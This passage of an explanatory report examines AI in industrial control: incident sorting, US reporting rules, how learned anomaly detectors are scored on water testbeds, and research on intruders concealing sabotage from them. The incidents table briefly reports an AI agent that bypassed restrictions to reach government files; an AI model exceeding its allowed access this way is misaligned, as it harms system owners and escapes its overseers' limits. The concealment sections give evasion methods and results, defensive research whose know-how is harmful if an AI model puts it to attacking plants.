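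Pulling over is a reasonable response to many side impacts, because a car standing in traffic endangers others, but the software did it in the wrong situation. A plant could fail in the same way. CISA lists holding a known safe state as one use for small models in local controllers, and which state is safe depends on what has gone wrong. Stopping a pump is right if the tank is about to overflow but wrong if the town is about to run out of water. A model that misjudges the tank's level could therefore cause harm while following the procedure its designers intended.

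The cases sort as follows:

| Date and target | AI's part | Known harm | Who reports it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, Monterrey water utility | Surveyed the office network, wrote tools, guessed passwords | Office network compromised; attempt on OT failed | Dragos, from material that Gambit recovered | Attack using AI |
| Made public August 2026, Siemens S7 PLCs in the US | Helped write exploitation scripts | No physical damage reported | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA | Attack using AI |
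| June 2026, Medicare statistics portal | Agent bypassed restrictions | Unauthorised access to files | Australian government and OpenAI, in Cyprus Mail | Failure, on OpenAI's account |
| October 2023, street in San Francisco | Driving software chose the wrong response | Pedestrian dragged about 6 metres | Cruise, in its recall notice | Failure |

The table lists four AI incidents. None was an AI-related attack with physical effects, and the only physical harm came from an accident. Because the cases were chosen to illustrate the categories, they cannot show how often each kind occurs, but they show why a count of "AI incidents" means little until the incidents are sorted by kind.

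### Why silence proves little

Nobody deceived or corrupted an AI component inside an industrial process in any of these cases, though researchers have done so on testbeds. Such attacks could occur for years without becoming public, so the lack of public cases does not show that real attackers cannot or do not carry them out.

There may be few worthwhile targets. According to Industrial Cyber, the sector assessments of January 2024 described AI as used mainly in functions that were already partly automated, and less for more complex tasks such as optimisation. Adoption has grown since, but the number of models that act on a process unattended remains unknown. If few do, a year with few incidents reflects the small number of targets more than their resistance to attack.

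A lack of public cases can be weak evidence that no attacks took place, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country has 200 plants where a model can change set points, and each has a 1% chance per year of an attack on that model. We would then expect two attacks a year. Suppose also that staff recognise one in ten of these as an attack, and that half of the recognised cases become public. Each plant then has a 0.05% chance per year (1% × 10% × 50%) of producing a public case. The chance that none of the 200 plants does so is 0.9995 to the power of 200, or about 90%, even though we expect two attacks.

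If each plant had a 10% chance of an attack, the same calculation would give a 37% chance of no public reports. Several years without reports would then be fairly good evidence against so high a rate. A lack of reports can therefore help to rule out widespread attacks, provided that recognition and publication are not much rarer than assumed, but it cannot rule out a few.

Staff may recognise even fewer attacks than the one in ten assumed. To establish that someone deceived a model, an investigator needs the exact inputs the model received, its version and its output at the time. A plant has little reason to keep all of these in normal operation, least of all for a model that only gives advice, and its historian may not supply the missing evidence. Suppose an intruder keeps the tank's pump running and falsifies only the copy of the level reading that goes to the detector. The historian will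 show the tank filling past 4 metres while the detector raised no alarm. Without a record of the detector's input, staff will probably conclude that the detector missed an obvious fault, and retrain it. If the intruder falsifies the reading at the sensor instead, the historian and the detector receive the same wrong number, so comparing them won't reveal the attack.

The three recent cases were discovered more through luck or outsiders than through the victims' own monitoring. Gambit recovered the files of the Mexican attackers. In Australia, Albanese complained that OpenAI gave no notification until 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach, and the investigation is to examine why government systems failed to detect it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and text messages reveal further delays and worries in Canberra. The Siemens advisory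 came from five federal agencies, two of which collect intelligence or investigate crimes. An attacker who quietly altered a waterworks' training data might leave no comparable evidence for outsiders to find.

Public databases of AI incidents cannot make up for this, because they depend largely on press reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects such reports and labels them as incidents or as hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is its entry for Monterrey. The entry adds no independent confirmation, because its summary is tagged "AI generated" and the explanation for its label refers to what "the article explicitly states". It also dates the attack on the utility from December 2025 to February 2026, the period of the whole Mexican campaign, whereas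 Dragos dates the first compromise of the utility to January. Counts of such entries would mostly reflect which attacks journalists had heard about.

### What operators in the US have to report

Compulsory reporting could reveal more cases. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), enacted in 2022, will require many companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

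These duties are not yet in force. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, then missed both the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the rule will take effect "likely in early 2027". It also describes who would be covered, including a general exemption for small businesses that has some exceptions, but this description is based on the proposal because the final text has not been published. Many respondents had asked CISA for a narrower scope, so the final number of organisations covered may well be lower than 316,000.

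Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else does so voluntarily, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Some sectors have other reporting duties. For example, some energy companies must report to the Department of Energy. A municipal waterworks that discovered tampering with its demand model today would not have to tell CISA.

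CISA improved its voluntary form on 9 November 2026. Reporters can now use it to say whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider, and to describe the attacker's behaviour in ATT&CK's terms. This will help CISA to link reports of similar break-ins. The form suits an attack such as the one in Monterrey, and reporters can record the AI's part under ATT&CK's entry for obtaining AI tools. It fits less well when a falsified weather feed makes the tank's demand model predict wrongly, because nobody has broken into the waterworks or tricked its staff, and the catalogue designed for attacks on models is ATLAS, not ATT&CK.

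Many AI incidents are likely to fall outside CIRCIA even once it is in force. National Law Review quotes the definition of a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it. A model that drifts until it overfills the tank causes harm, but without an intruder it is doubtful that anything happened without lawful authority. The incident must also be substantial, for instance by seriously affecting safety or disrupting operations. If an intruder tests whether the detector can be fooled and then leaves the tank alone, the operator may have nothing to report, even though a report would give other waterworks a useful warning.

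The 72-hour reporting deadline is also a weak safeguard against this kind of attack, because it runs from when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A company that finds ransomware on its screens knows at once, but one that sees its detector miss a fault, blames an ageing sensor and replaces it may never form that belief, and so never has to report the attack.

Reports may not reach the public either. Information that companies now submit voluntarily can qualify for protection from disclosure, which encourages companies to report but gives outside researchers fewer incidents to count. Even when the law requires a report, it may be incomplete. In the San Francisco case, Cruise's first reports to the road-safety agency omitted that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian.

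## How well do AI-based detectors find attacks when no one is trying to fool them?

Researchers test detectors mainly on recordings from testbeds, because few attacks on industrial processes become public and because testbed recordings show when each attack began and ended. On the most popular recording, good detectors now flag about 80% of the time that the system is under attack. That figure is a poor guide to their performance in a waterworks, because many tests use information that an operator would not have, and because attacks take up a much larger share of a test recording than of a plant's normal operation. The tests also leave out intruders who adapt to the detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and Galelli, 2019) studies such intruders.

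### From readings to an alarm

A reconstruction-based detector analyzes sensor readings instead of network traffic. It learns only from normal operation, which suits industrial plants because their records contain hardly any attacks. It works in four steps.

1. Engineers train a model on normal readings. They first scale every reading to run from 0 to 1, so that a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour does not outweigh a level of 3 metres.
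2. In operation, the model produces its own version of each reading. A forecasting model predicts the next readings from the last few. An autoencoder compresses the current readings into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds the originals from it, which works well for familiar combinations and badly for strange ones.
3. Software subtracts the model's value from each measured value, squares these residuals and averages them. The result is the anomaly score for that moment.
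4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

With *p* readings, where *xᵢ* is a measured value and *x̂ᵢ* the model's version of it, the score is (1/*p*) × Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)².

When an intruder freezes our tank's level reading, the residual reaches 10 centimetres after five minutes, or 0.02 of the sensor's range. If the detector also reads the inflow and the pump's power consumption, and the model predicts both exactly, the score is 0.02² ÷ 3, or about 0.00013. After 20 minutes the residual is four times as large and the score is sixteen times as large, about 0.0021. The residual grows like this only if the model has learned how level depends on flow. If the model predicted the level from recent level readings alone, its predictions would follow the frozen reading and the detector might never raise an alarm.

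Averaging can hide an attack on a single sensor. In a plant with 51 inputs, the same frozen reading would produce a score only one seventeenth as high. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, therefore prefer the largest single error to the average. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, weight each error by how much it normally varies, on its own and together with the others, so that an error in a usually steady reading counts for more.

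The threshold can also come from normal data. The detector *PhaseNet++* (2026) sets it at the 99th percentile of scores on data held out from training. Even if the plant keeps behaving as it did in that data, 1% of normal moments will exceed the threshold. At one decision per second, that is 864 seconds of false alarms a day.

### The plants behind the test data

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Each of its six stages, from water intake to disposal, has its own PLC. The best-known SWaT dataset contains readings taken every second for eleven days from 51 sensors and actuators. The plant ran normally for seven days, and during the other four, researchers attacked it by altering traffic between the PLCs and the SCADA system, for instance to shut down a pump. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*,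 count 36 attacks, while *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) gives 41.

The same Singapore centre built Water Distribution (WADI), a testbed for the network that carries treated water to consumers. It has 123 sensor and actuator channels, according to *Ti-iLSTM* (2026). The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL) was a competition that used data from a computer model of a town's water network. Some newer studies also use HAI, a dataset from a testbed that connects real controllers to simulated equipment.

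A detector that does well on one of these datasets may do badly on another, and researchers seldom check. Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed industrial intrusion detectors, and found that the papers used 1.3 datasets on average and only a third used any public dataset. SWaT's researchers ran each attack only once, so nobody can use the dataset to measure how reliably a detector catches a given type of attack.

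Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, identified 83 datasets, only 15.7% of which came from real operations. They also found almost no evidence recorded at the field devices (Level 0 of the Purdue model). If an intruder falsifies a reading at the sensor, only a record from that level would preserve the true value.

### What an F1 score of 0.88 means

Researchers usually judge a detector second by second, using precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged seconds that fall within an attack, and recall is the share of attack seconds that the detector flags. If an attack lasts 160 seconds and the detector flags 100 seconds, 80 of them during the attack, its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. In this example it is about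 0.62.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained eleven detectors on normal SWaT data and tested them under one set of rules. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. Five of the eleven give an idea of the spread:

| Detector | Basis of its score | F1 | Attack samples missed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 successive sets of readings | 0.88 | 20% | 140 s |
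| Local outlier factor | How thinly normal data surround the reading | 0.88 | 14% | 37 s |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one set of readings | 0.87 | 20% | 117 s |
| Principal component analysis | Error in rebuilding with a linear formula | 0.81 | 31% | 1.5 s |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate the reading from the rest | 0.73 | 42% | 4.5 s |

The linear method comes within 0.07 of the best neural network and trains in about a hundredth of the time. Sarfraz and colleagues argue that simple baselines perform as well as or better than leading deep-learning detectors. One of their baselines flags any reading outside the range seen in normal operation. An operator has little reason to adopt a neural detector, which is harder to check, unless it clearly beats such a rule.

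The length of the attacks distorts these scores a good deal. Ozbek and colleagues count 54,621 attack seconds in SWaT, and Shi and colleagues report that one attack lasted ten hours, or about 36,000 seconds. A detector that flagged all of that attack, missed every other one and never gave a false alarm would have a recall of about 66% and an F1 of about 0.79, ahead of four of the eleven detectors.

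The labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. Lamberts and colleagues note that the effects of an attack on SWaT may appear some time after it starts and continue after it ends, until the process settles. If a detector keeps its alarm on while the tanks are still recovering, those alarms are counted as false even though the disturbance is real.

Scores on other processes can be much higher. *SRLR* (2025) compares detectors on a load frequency control system, which keeps a power grid's frequency steady by adjusting generation. The best had an F1 of 0.99, but not every detector did well on this system. Another flagged every attack but had a precision of only 16%, for an F1 of 0.27.

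### How one hit becomes a thousand

Many published scores are higher because of a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any second of an attack, the rule counts every second of that attack as detected. False alarms outside the attack still count one by one.

A hypothetical 10,000-second recording contains one 1,000-second attack. In place of a detector, we use a program that ignores the sensors and flags each second at random with a probability of 0.5%. On average, it flags 5 seconds during the attack and 45 outside it.

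| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds counted as detected | 5 | 1,000 |
| False alarm seconds | 45 | 45 |
| Precision | 10% | 96% |
| Recall | 0.5% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The program needs only one correct guess, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 tries is above 99%. Longer attacks make this easier. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) reproduced an earlier result in which random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 under point adjustment. The rule also raises the scores of real detectors. In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

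*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) adopts point adjustment on the grounds that a plant needs to know whether a detector caught an anomaly, and how often its score crossed the threshold matters little. At our tank, one early alarm is indeed enough to send someone to the pump. But point adjustment credits a single hit with every second of the attack and counts a false alarm as only one second, so it rewards detectors that go off often. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score for such cases that combines the share of attacks detected with the ordinary precision. Our random program would score 0.18 on it.

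Neither rule accounts for delay unless researchers add a time limit. An alarm 54 minutes into the attack on the tank, one minute before the overflow, would earn the same credit as one in the first minute. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes a version that gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set time of the start.

The newer metrics are more reliable, though some can still give random detectors high scores. Lyu ran random detectors on six collections of time series, not including SWaT or WADI, and measured how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. A single random run did not easily reach that mark under any of the newer metrics, but the best of several runs did under some. Under a metric called affiliation F1, the best of three random runs reached it on a quarter of the series in the main collection, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Metrics based on precision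 and recall hardly changed on that collection. Readers therefore need to know how many runs a published score comes from. Ozbek and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting averages over three runs.

### Tests that give away part of the answer

A fair test uses data that the model has had no chance to learn from. This is hard to arrange with readings taken every second, because the tank's level at 12:00:01 is almost exactly its level at 12:00:00. If researchers split the readings at random, nearly every test reading has a very similar one in the training data. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. Ozbek and colleagues split the data this way for ten of their eleven detectors and list it among their study's limitations. They trained and tested the other detector, the sequence autoencoder, on data from separate periods. It still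 ranked first, although its scores are for 30-second windows and so are not strictly comparable with the others.

Leakage also hides how changes in the plant affect a detector's performance. When a detector is trained on a random sample of seconds, its training data includes readings from the same days as its test, but a detector at a waterworks has to classify next month's readings using a model built from last month's.

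Shi and colleagues tested five published detectors, keeping the data in chronological order. They set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. On the later SWaT recording, four of the detectors flagged about 80% of the normal seconds. The fifth, GeCo, which derives formulas for the process from normal data, flagged 1.3%. The researchers could not establish what had changed in the plant. An operator using any of the other four would have had an alarm sounding most of the day with no attack under way, and would presumably have switched it off.

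The ordering of the scores was often still useful. For one of the four detectors, continually recalculating the threshold from recent scores cut the false-alarm rate from about 80% to 3.3%, while the detector flagged 71% of attack seconds. A 3.3% rate still amounts to 48 minutes of false alarms a day. For another, the same method left a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and a recall of only 16.4%. Changing the threshold cannot fix a third detector, TranAD, because it scored attack seconds higher than normal ones only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. This was partly due to the ten-hour attack.

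Many studies avoid the difficulty by using the test labels to choose the threshold. Sarfraz and colleagues define the usual F1 as the best value that any threshold achieves on the test data, and Lyu calls this the standard procedure. This score measures what a detector could achieve if someone knew the best threshold in advance. Ozbek and colleagues use a milder version, tuning the threshold on one set of labelled attacks and testing it on another. A waterworks that has never recorded an attack on its own process can do neither, so it has to set the threshold from normal data. On HAI, Shi and colleagues did this for two ways of scoring the same residuals, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.5% with each. One had a rate of 0.51% but found only 38% of attack seconds. The other found 72%, but its false-alarm rate was 2.19%.

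### Attacks that were missing from the training data

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of both attacks and normal operation. They often score above 99%, but usually in tests on the same types of attack they were trained on. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) measured how well such detectors handle new types. They used network traffic from a miniature gas pipeline, with 35 types of attack in seven categories, and repeatedly trained three kinds of model, leaving out one category each time.

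A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on every category of attack found 97.8% of the packets in which an attacker had changed the control settings. It found 2.2% when that category was left out of training. Leaving out a category of malicious commands likewise reduced the share of them that a neural network found from 90.3% to 6.3%. But even without training on attacks that misused the protocol's function codes, both models found nearly all of them. They also easily caught false pressure readings with absurd values, but tended to miss one type of attack whose false readings were mostly within the normal range, as a simple range check would.

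These results do not apply directly to reconstruction-based detectors. Such a detector is trained without attacks, so every attack is new to it, and detection depends on whether the attack disturbs the relations between readings. However, Kus and colleagues note that models trained only on normal data generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms. If researchers tune the detector's threshold on labelled attacks, its score again depends partly on which attacks they used.

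More recent studies find similar limits, mostly in network traffic. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was right 95.1% of the time on one dataset and 99.8% on another, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers trained it on one and tested it on the other. The data came from general computer and device networks. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in industrial networks, and considers whether the models relied on shortcuts such as port numbers, which differ between networks. A model trained on plant readings from SWaT, which has 51 channels, can't be expected to work unchanged on WADI, which has 123. Each plant has to train its own model, so a vendor's success at one site is weak evidence that its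 detector will work at another.

A detector may also recognise that something is wrong without being able to tell what. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) trained a random forest on SWaT. The model's F1, averaged over the classes, was 85% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, and 38% when it had to distinguish several kinds of behaviour. The test included no unseen attacks, but the result still matters to the person who answers the alarm, because a frozen level sensor and a pump that someone has switched off call for different responses.

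### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks make up 12% of Ozbek and colleagues' SWaT data. They make up 21% of the test windows for *PhaseNet++* and 60% of the WADI samples on which *Ti-iLSTM* tests its model. In a plant that suffers one 30-minute attack a year, they make up less than 0.006% of the time. This changes precision drastically, even if the detector works exactly as well as before. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) writes the relation as

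precision = (recall × *a*) ÷ (recall × *a* + *f*)

where *a* is the share of time under attack and *f* is the share of all time that consists of false alarms.

Suppose a detector makes one decision a second, finds 80% of attack seconds and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of normal seconds. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, and an attack takes up 1,800 of them.

- **Real alarms:** 80% of 1,800 is 1,440 seconds.
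- **False alarms:** 0.1% of the other 31,534,200 is about 31,534 seconds.
- **Precision:** 1,440 ÷ (1,440 + 31,534) is about 4.4%.

So about 4% of the alarm seconds fall during a real attack, and that assumes an optimistic false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The autoencoder in the table above had an F1 of 0.87 and a recall of 80%, so its precision must have been about 95%. Given the share of attacks in the data, that means a false-alarm rate of nearly 0.6%. At our plant with one attack a year, the same detector's precision would be about 0.8%.

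However, software normally groups neighbouring alarm seconds into a single event. If false alarms come in runs of a minute, the 31,534 false seconds become about 526 events a year, or ten a week, which staff can check. But the attack's 1,440 alarm seconds also become one event, so the share of alarms that are real falls from 4% to 0.2%. The weekly number of checks is more useful to an operator than this share, because the operator can weigh it against the damage that a missed attack would do.

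Grouping also changes what recall means. A detector that finds 80% of attack seconds may detect every attack with some gaps, or it may detect four out of five attacks in full and miss the fifth. The first detector would protect the tank almost perfectly, but the second would occasionally let it flood.

A waiting rule can further reduce the number of checks. If an alarm has to last ten seconds before it reaches the operator's screen, isolated false alarms disappear, and the delay is trivial when the tank needs 55 minutes to overflow. The rule does not help with the long false alarms that follow a change in the plant, and the results of Shi and colleagues suggest that these are the greater problem. Some alarms that a security researcher would count as false may still help a maintenance team, because a leaking valve or a failing pump can also trigger them.

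### Products and working plants

Commercial products have had some independent testing. In July 2021, MITRE's foundation published the results of its first ATT&CK evaluation for industrial control systems. The foundation staged an intrusion modelled on Triton, malware that struck the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It recorded which of the intruder's steps five vendors' products detected, but did not rank the products.

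Unlike the SWaT studies, the evaluation tested whether products could detect an intruder's steps through a network and its controllers. A product could use fixed rules, learned models or both, so good results would be evidence for the product as a whole more than for its AI. A staged intrusion also cannot show how many false alarms a product would raise in a year of normal operation.

Surveys that ask operators how quickly they discovered an intrusion leave out intrusions that went unnoticed, so the reported times tend to make detection look faster than it is. Some quick discoveries may also have come from a firewall log or an observant technician rather than an AI-based detector. A vendor's detection rate, such as 99%, means little unless the vendor states whether it is a percentage of seconds or of attacks, how much of the test data consisted of attacks, and who chose the threshold.

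The most useful evidence would come from running a detector silently in a working plant for a year, with staff checking each alarm. Lamberts and colleagues report that operators rarely share the data that researchers need, and Kampourakis and colleagues found no tests on a live data stream in the evaluation practices they audited. A year-long trial would measure false alarms well, but it would probably include no real attack, so recall would still have to be estimated from staged ones.

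## Can an intruder hide from a detector that has learned the plant's normal behaviour?

The Stuxnet malware replayed valid readings to the supervisory system while it sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) cites this combination as a model of a sophisticated attack. Replay can also deceive a learned detector. The replayed readings were recorded while the plant was running normally and are consistent with one another, so the residual stays small whatever the equipment is doing.

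A full replay requires control of nearly every reading that the detector uses. Researchers have since tested intruders who control only some of the readings, and in most experiments these intruders could still hide much of an attack. The results depend heavily on whether the false readings only have to deceive the detector or also have to cause the damage. Most of these results come from altering recorded readings, not from tampering with a running plant.

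### Hiding as an optimisation problem

Erba and colleagues use the term concealment attack for evasion that hides a physical disturbance from an anomaly detector by falsifying readings. Let *xᵢ* be the *p* true readings during the disturbance, *δᵢ* the intruder's changes, *x̂ᵢ* the model's version of each reading and *θ* the alarm threshold. The intruder needs changes for which

(1/*p*) × Σ(*x̂ᵢ* − (*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*))² ≤ *θ*

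with *δᵢ* = 0 for every reading that the intruder cannot alter. The model calculates *x̂ᵢ* from the falsified readings, so a change to one reading also affects the errors of the others. Because the score is an average, the intruder can leave some readings looking odd if the rest fit well enough.

If an intruder at our tank freezes only the level reading, a detector with a 10-centimetre limit raises an alarm after five minutes, because the reported level no longer fits the flow. To stay hidden, the intruder must also falsify the flow reading and the pump's status, or do less harm. If the false level stays within 10 centimetres of the true one, the water can reach only about 4.1 metres before the reported level passes 4 metres, which is still below the rim at 5 metres.

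The 10-centimetre limit works only if the detector keeps track of the error over time. Suppose instead that it forecasts each minute's level from the last reported level and the current flow. The town's demand varies, so engineers allow the forecast an error of up to 0.5 centimetres a minute, equivalent to 15 cubic metres an hour. An intruder who falsifies the reading on its way to the PLC can then understate the rise by 0.5 centimetres every minute. By the time the reported level reaches 4 metres, the true level is 4.67. The pump stops, the town draws the tank down, and during the next filling the water reaches the rim while the reported level is still 3.75 metres. The attack takes almost seven hours, and no single forecast is off by more than 0.5 centimetres. Some detectors add up successive forecast errors for this reason.

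### How far recall falls

The intruder that Erba and colleagues study sits between the PLCs and the SCADA system, which passes readings on to the detector. The physical sabotage has already happened in the recordings, and the intruder only has to hide it. The team compared three methods:

- **Replay:** the intruder sends readings recorded at the same hour some days earlier and needs to know nothing about the detector.
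- **White-box concealment:** the intruder knows the model and its threshold, and searches within each sensor's normal range for values that bring the score down.
- **Black-box concealment:** the intruder knows only that the detector is a learned model. A separate autoencoder, trained on intercepted normal readings, turns the disturbed readings into normal-looking ones.

The black-box intruder never tests readings on the detector, because a failed attempt could raise an alarm.

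The team used data from the simulated water network BATADAL and the water-distribution testbed WADI. Their main target was an autoencoder. They also attacked a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier readings, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for short patterns in the readings. The table shows each detector's recall, counted by time step.

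| Detector and data | No concealment | Replay, all sensors | White-box, all sensors | Black-box, all sensors | Black-box, 4 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, BATADAL | 60% | 0% | 14% | 14% | 49% |
| Autoencoder, WADI | 68% | 7% | 7% | 31% | 27% |
| LSTM, BATADAL | 63% | 0% | not tested | 12% | 38% |
| CNN, BATADAL | 67% | 0% | not tested | 18% | 50% |

The black-box intruder's autoencoder had a different design from the LSTM and CNN detectors, yet its output evaded both. Keeping the choice of detector secret therefore gives an operator limited protection.

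The black-box intruder does not need much data either. When the intruder had only a random 5% of the normal BATADAL recording, or about 18 days, average recall still fell to 22%. For WADI, 5% is only 16 hours, and the paper gives conflicting recall figures of 24% and 50%, both well below the original 68%.

These figures probably overstate how well an intruder can hide, because they count time steps rather than attacks. If a detector flags 14% of a 55-minute attack on the tank, the alarm sounds for nearly eight minutes, which is long enough to send someone to the pump. But the figures are averages, so the detector may have missed some attacks entirely.

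### How many sensors an intruder needs

On WADI, a white-box intruder who controlled two of the 82 readings cut the detector's recall from 68% to 25%, and controlling four cut it to 12%. Hiding was harder on BATADAL, where controlling four of the 43 readings cut recall from 60% to 35%, and controlling ten cut it to 22%.

These counts assume a well-placed intruder. Erba and colleagues chose the sensors that their unrestricted attacks had altered most often, whereas a real intruder has to use whatever the compromised device provides. They therefore also tested an intruder who controls the sensors of a single PLC:

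| Intruder with one PLC | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | 36% | 64% |
| White-box | 34% | 12% |
| Black-box, can read all sensors | 34% | 36% |
| Black-box, can read only that PLC's sensors | 39% | 45% |

The bottom row may be the most useful to an operator. In it, an intruder who had broken into one remote station, could not see the rest of the network and knew nothing about the detector still cut the detector's recall by about a third.

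Replaying old readings for only some sensors often makes an intruder easier to detect. When the intruder replayed 25 of BATADAL's 43 readings, the detector's recall rose from 60% to 94%, because the old levels did not match the current flows. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the intruder controls at least 95% of the readings, but their results are mixed. Replaying four well-chosen WADI readings cut recall to 44%, and replaying one PLC's readings on BATADAL worked almost as well as the white-box method. A mismatch between old and new readings helps the defender only if the physical process links those readings closely.

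### A live test on the WADI testbed

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector on the WADI testbed while it was operating. They trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 sensors sampled every ten seconds. During another seven hours without any attack, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then repeated five attacks from the WADI dataset, lasting between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them when they were not concealed, but none when the team hid them with either of its two new methods.

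The test shows that an intruder can produce false readings fast enough to keep up with a plant's real ones. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of readings. The white-box method had averaged 0.6 seconds per set on recorded WADI data. That is fast enough when readings are ten seconds apart, but the WADI readings were one second apart, and some sets probably took longer than that.

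The researchers simulated the false readings instead of tampering with network traffic, and they gave the intruder control of every sensor, so the experiment does not show that an intruder could have got false readings to the detector. Five short episodes are also too few to estimate a success rate.

### When the false reading must also do the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their experiments on recorded attacks from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade it only by giving up the intended physical effect.

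In one of these attacks, a falsified level sensor makes a tank appear much fuller than it is, so the plant runs it too low. The researchers first tested a CNN that monitored only this level, and found a false signal that kept the reported level high and matched the model's predictions. When they added a second reading to the model, the best false signal they could find still matched the predictions, but it no longer reported a high level and would not have emptied the tank. Autoencoders gave the same result. For another attack, on a flow sensor, the search failed even against a model that monitored a single reading. When the researchers also limited the size of the changes, every attempt failed.

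The disagreement probably arises because the false readings have to achieve different things. The choice of detector does not explain it, since the CNN that Erba and colleagues evaded follows a design that Kravchik and Shabtai had published in 2018. In the SWaT attacks, the false reading itself causes the damage, so it must be wrong enough to make the controller act wrongly, yet close enough to the other readings to pass the detector. An intruder who wants our tank to overflow in this way has to send the PLC a level that is a full metre too low, while a detector that also receives untampered flow readings tolerates an error of only 10 centimetres. In the experiments by Erba and colleagues, something else causes the damage and the false readings go only to the detector, so any normal-looking values will do.

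An operator can tell how hard it would be for an intruder to hide by tracing where the detector gets its data. Hiding is harder if the intruder can alter only a sensor signal that both the PLC and the detector use, which is the case Kravchik and Shabtai studied. It is easier if the detector gets a separate copy of the signal from the SCADA system or the historian, or if the intruder has taken over the PLC.

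The negative result is also weaker evidence than the positive ones, because failing to find an evasion does not prove that none exists. The slow attack on the tank shows one way a false reading might do damage while staying within a detector's limits. Kravchik and Shabtai acknowledge that they tested only the attacks in the dataset and that the real plant might respond differently from their model. Their conclusion that operators can "trust the decisions of the method" goes further than these tests support.

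### What changes on a real network

Altering a recording is much easier than altering traffic in a running plant. Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* that altering a recording assumes an intruder who can read and change data anywhere in the system, with no delay and unlimited computing power. They reviewed nine published attack methods to see which an intruder could carry out in practice.

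Erba and colleagues expected no particular difficulty with four of the nine methods: replay and three from Erba's own earlier work. They may have been generous towards their own methods, but their objections to the other five are specific. Some require recordings of the plant under attack to train a substitute for the detector, and collecting those recordings would set off the real detector. Others alter a whole series of readings together, including some that the plant has already sent. To use these, an intruder would have to know future readings or rewrite the historian.

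One of the five is the method by Zizzo and colleagues, which produced the earlier finding that an intruder had to alter about three of 12 sensors. It requires an accurate prediction of how the plant will respond to sabotage, which Erba, Murillo and colleagues doubt an intruder would have. The figure of three sensors is therefore better treated as an estimate for an exceptionally well-informed intruder.

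An intruder who controls the traffic of only one PLC cannot hide a disturbance that also shows up in another PLC's sensors. The second PLC may also use the first one's readings to make its own control decisions. If the pump at our tank had a separate PLC that received the level over the network, a false level meant only for the detector could also start or stop the pump. Recorded data cannot show such side effects, because the recorded plant does not react to the falsified values.

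The team built an emulated water network to study these effects. In it, a simulated process supplies readings to PLCs, which exchange them through a real industrial protocol. They found that replaying captured network packets could trigger network errors, which kept the false values from arriving in the intended pattern. These errors could give an intruder away, although we cannot tell from an emulation how often they would occur in a working plant.

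### An intruder who can query the detector

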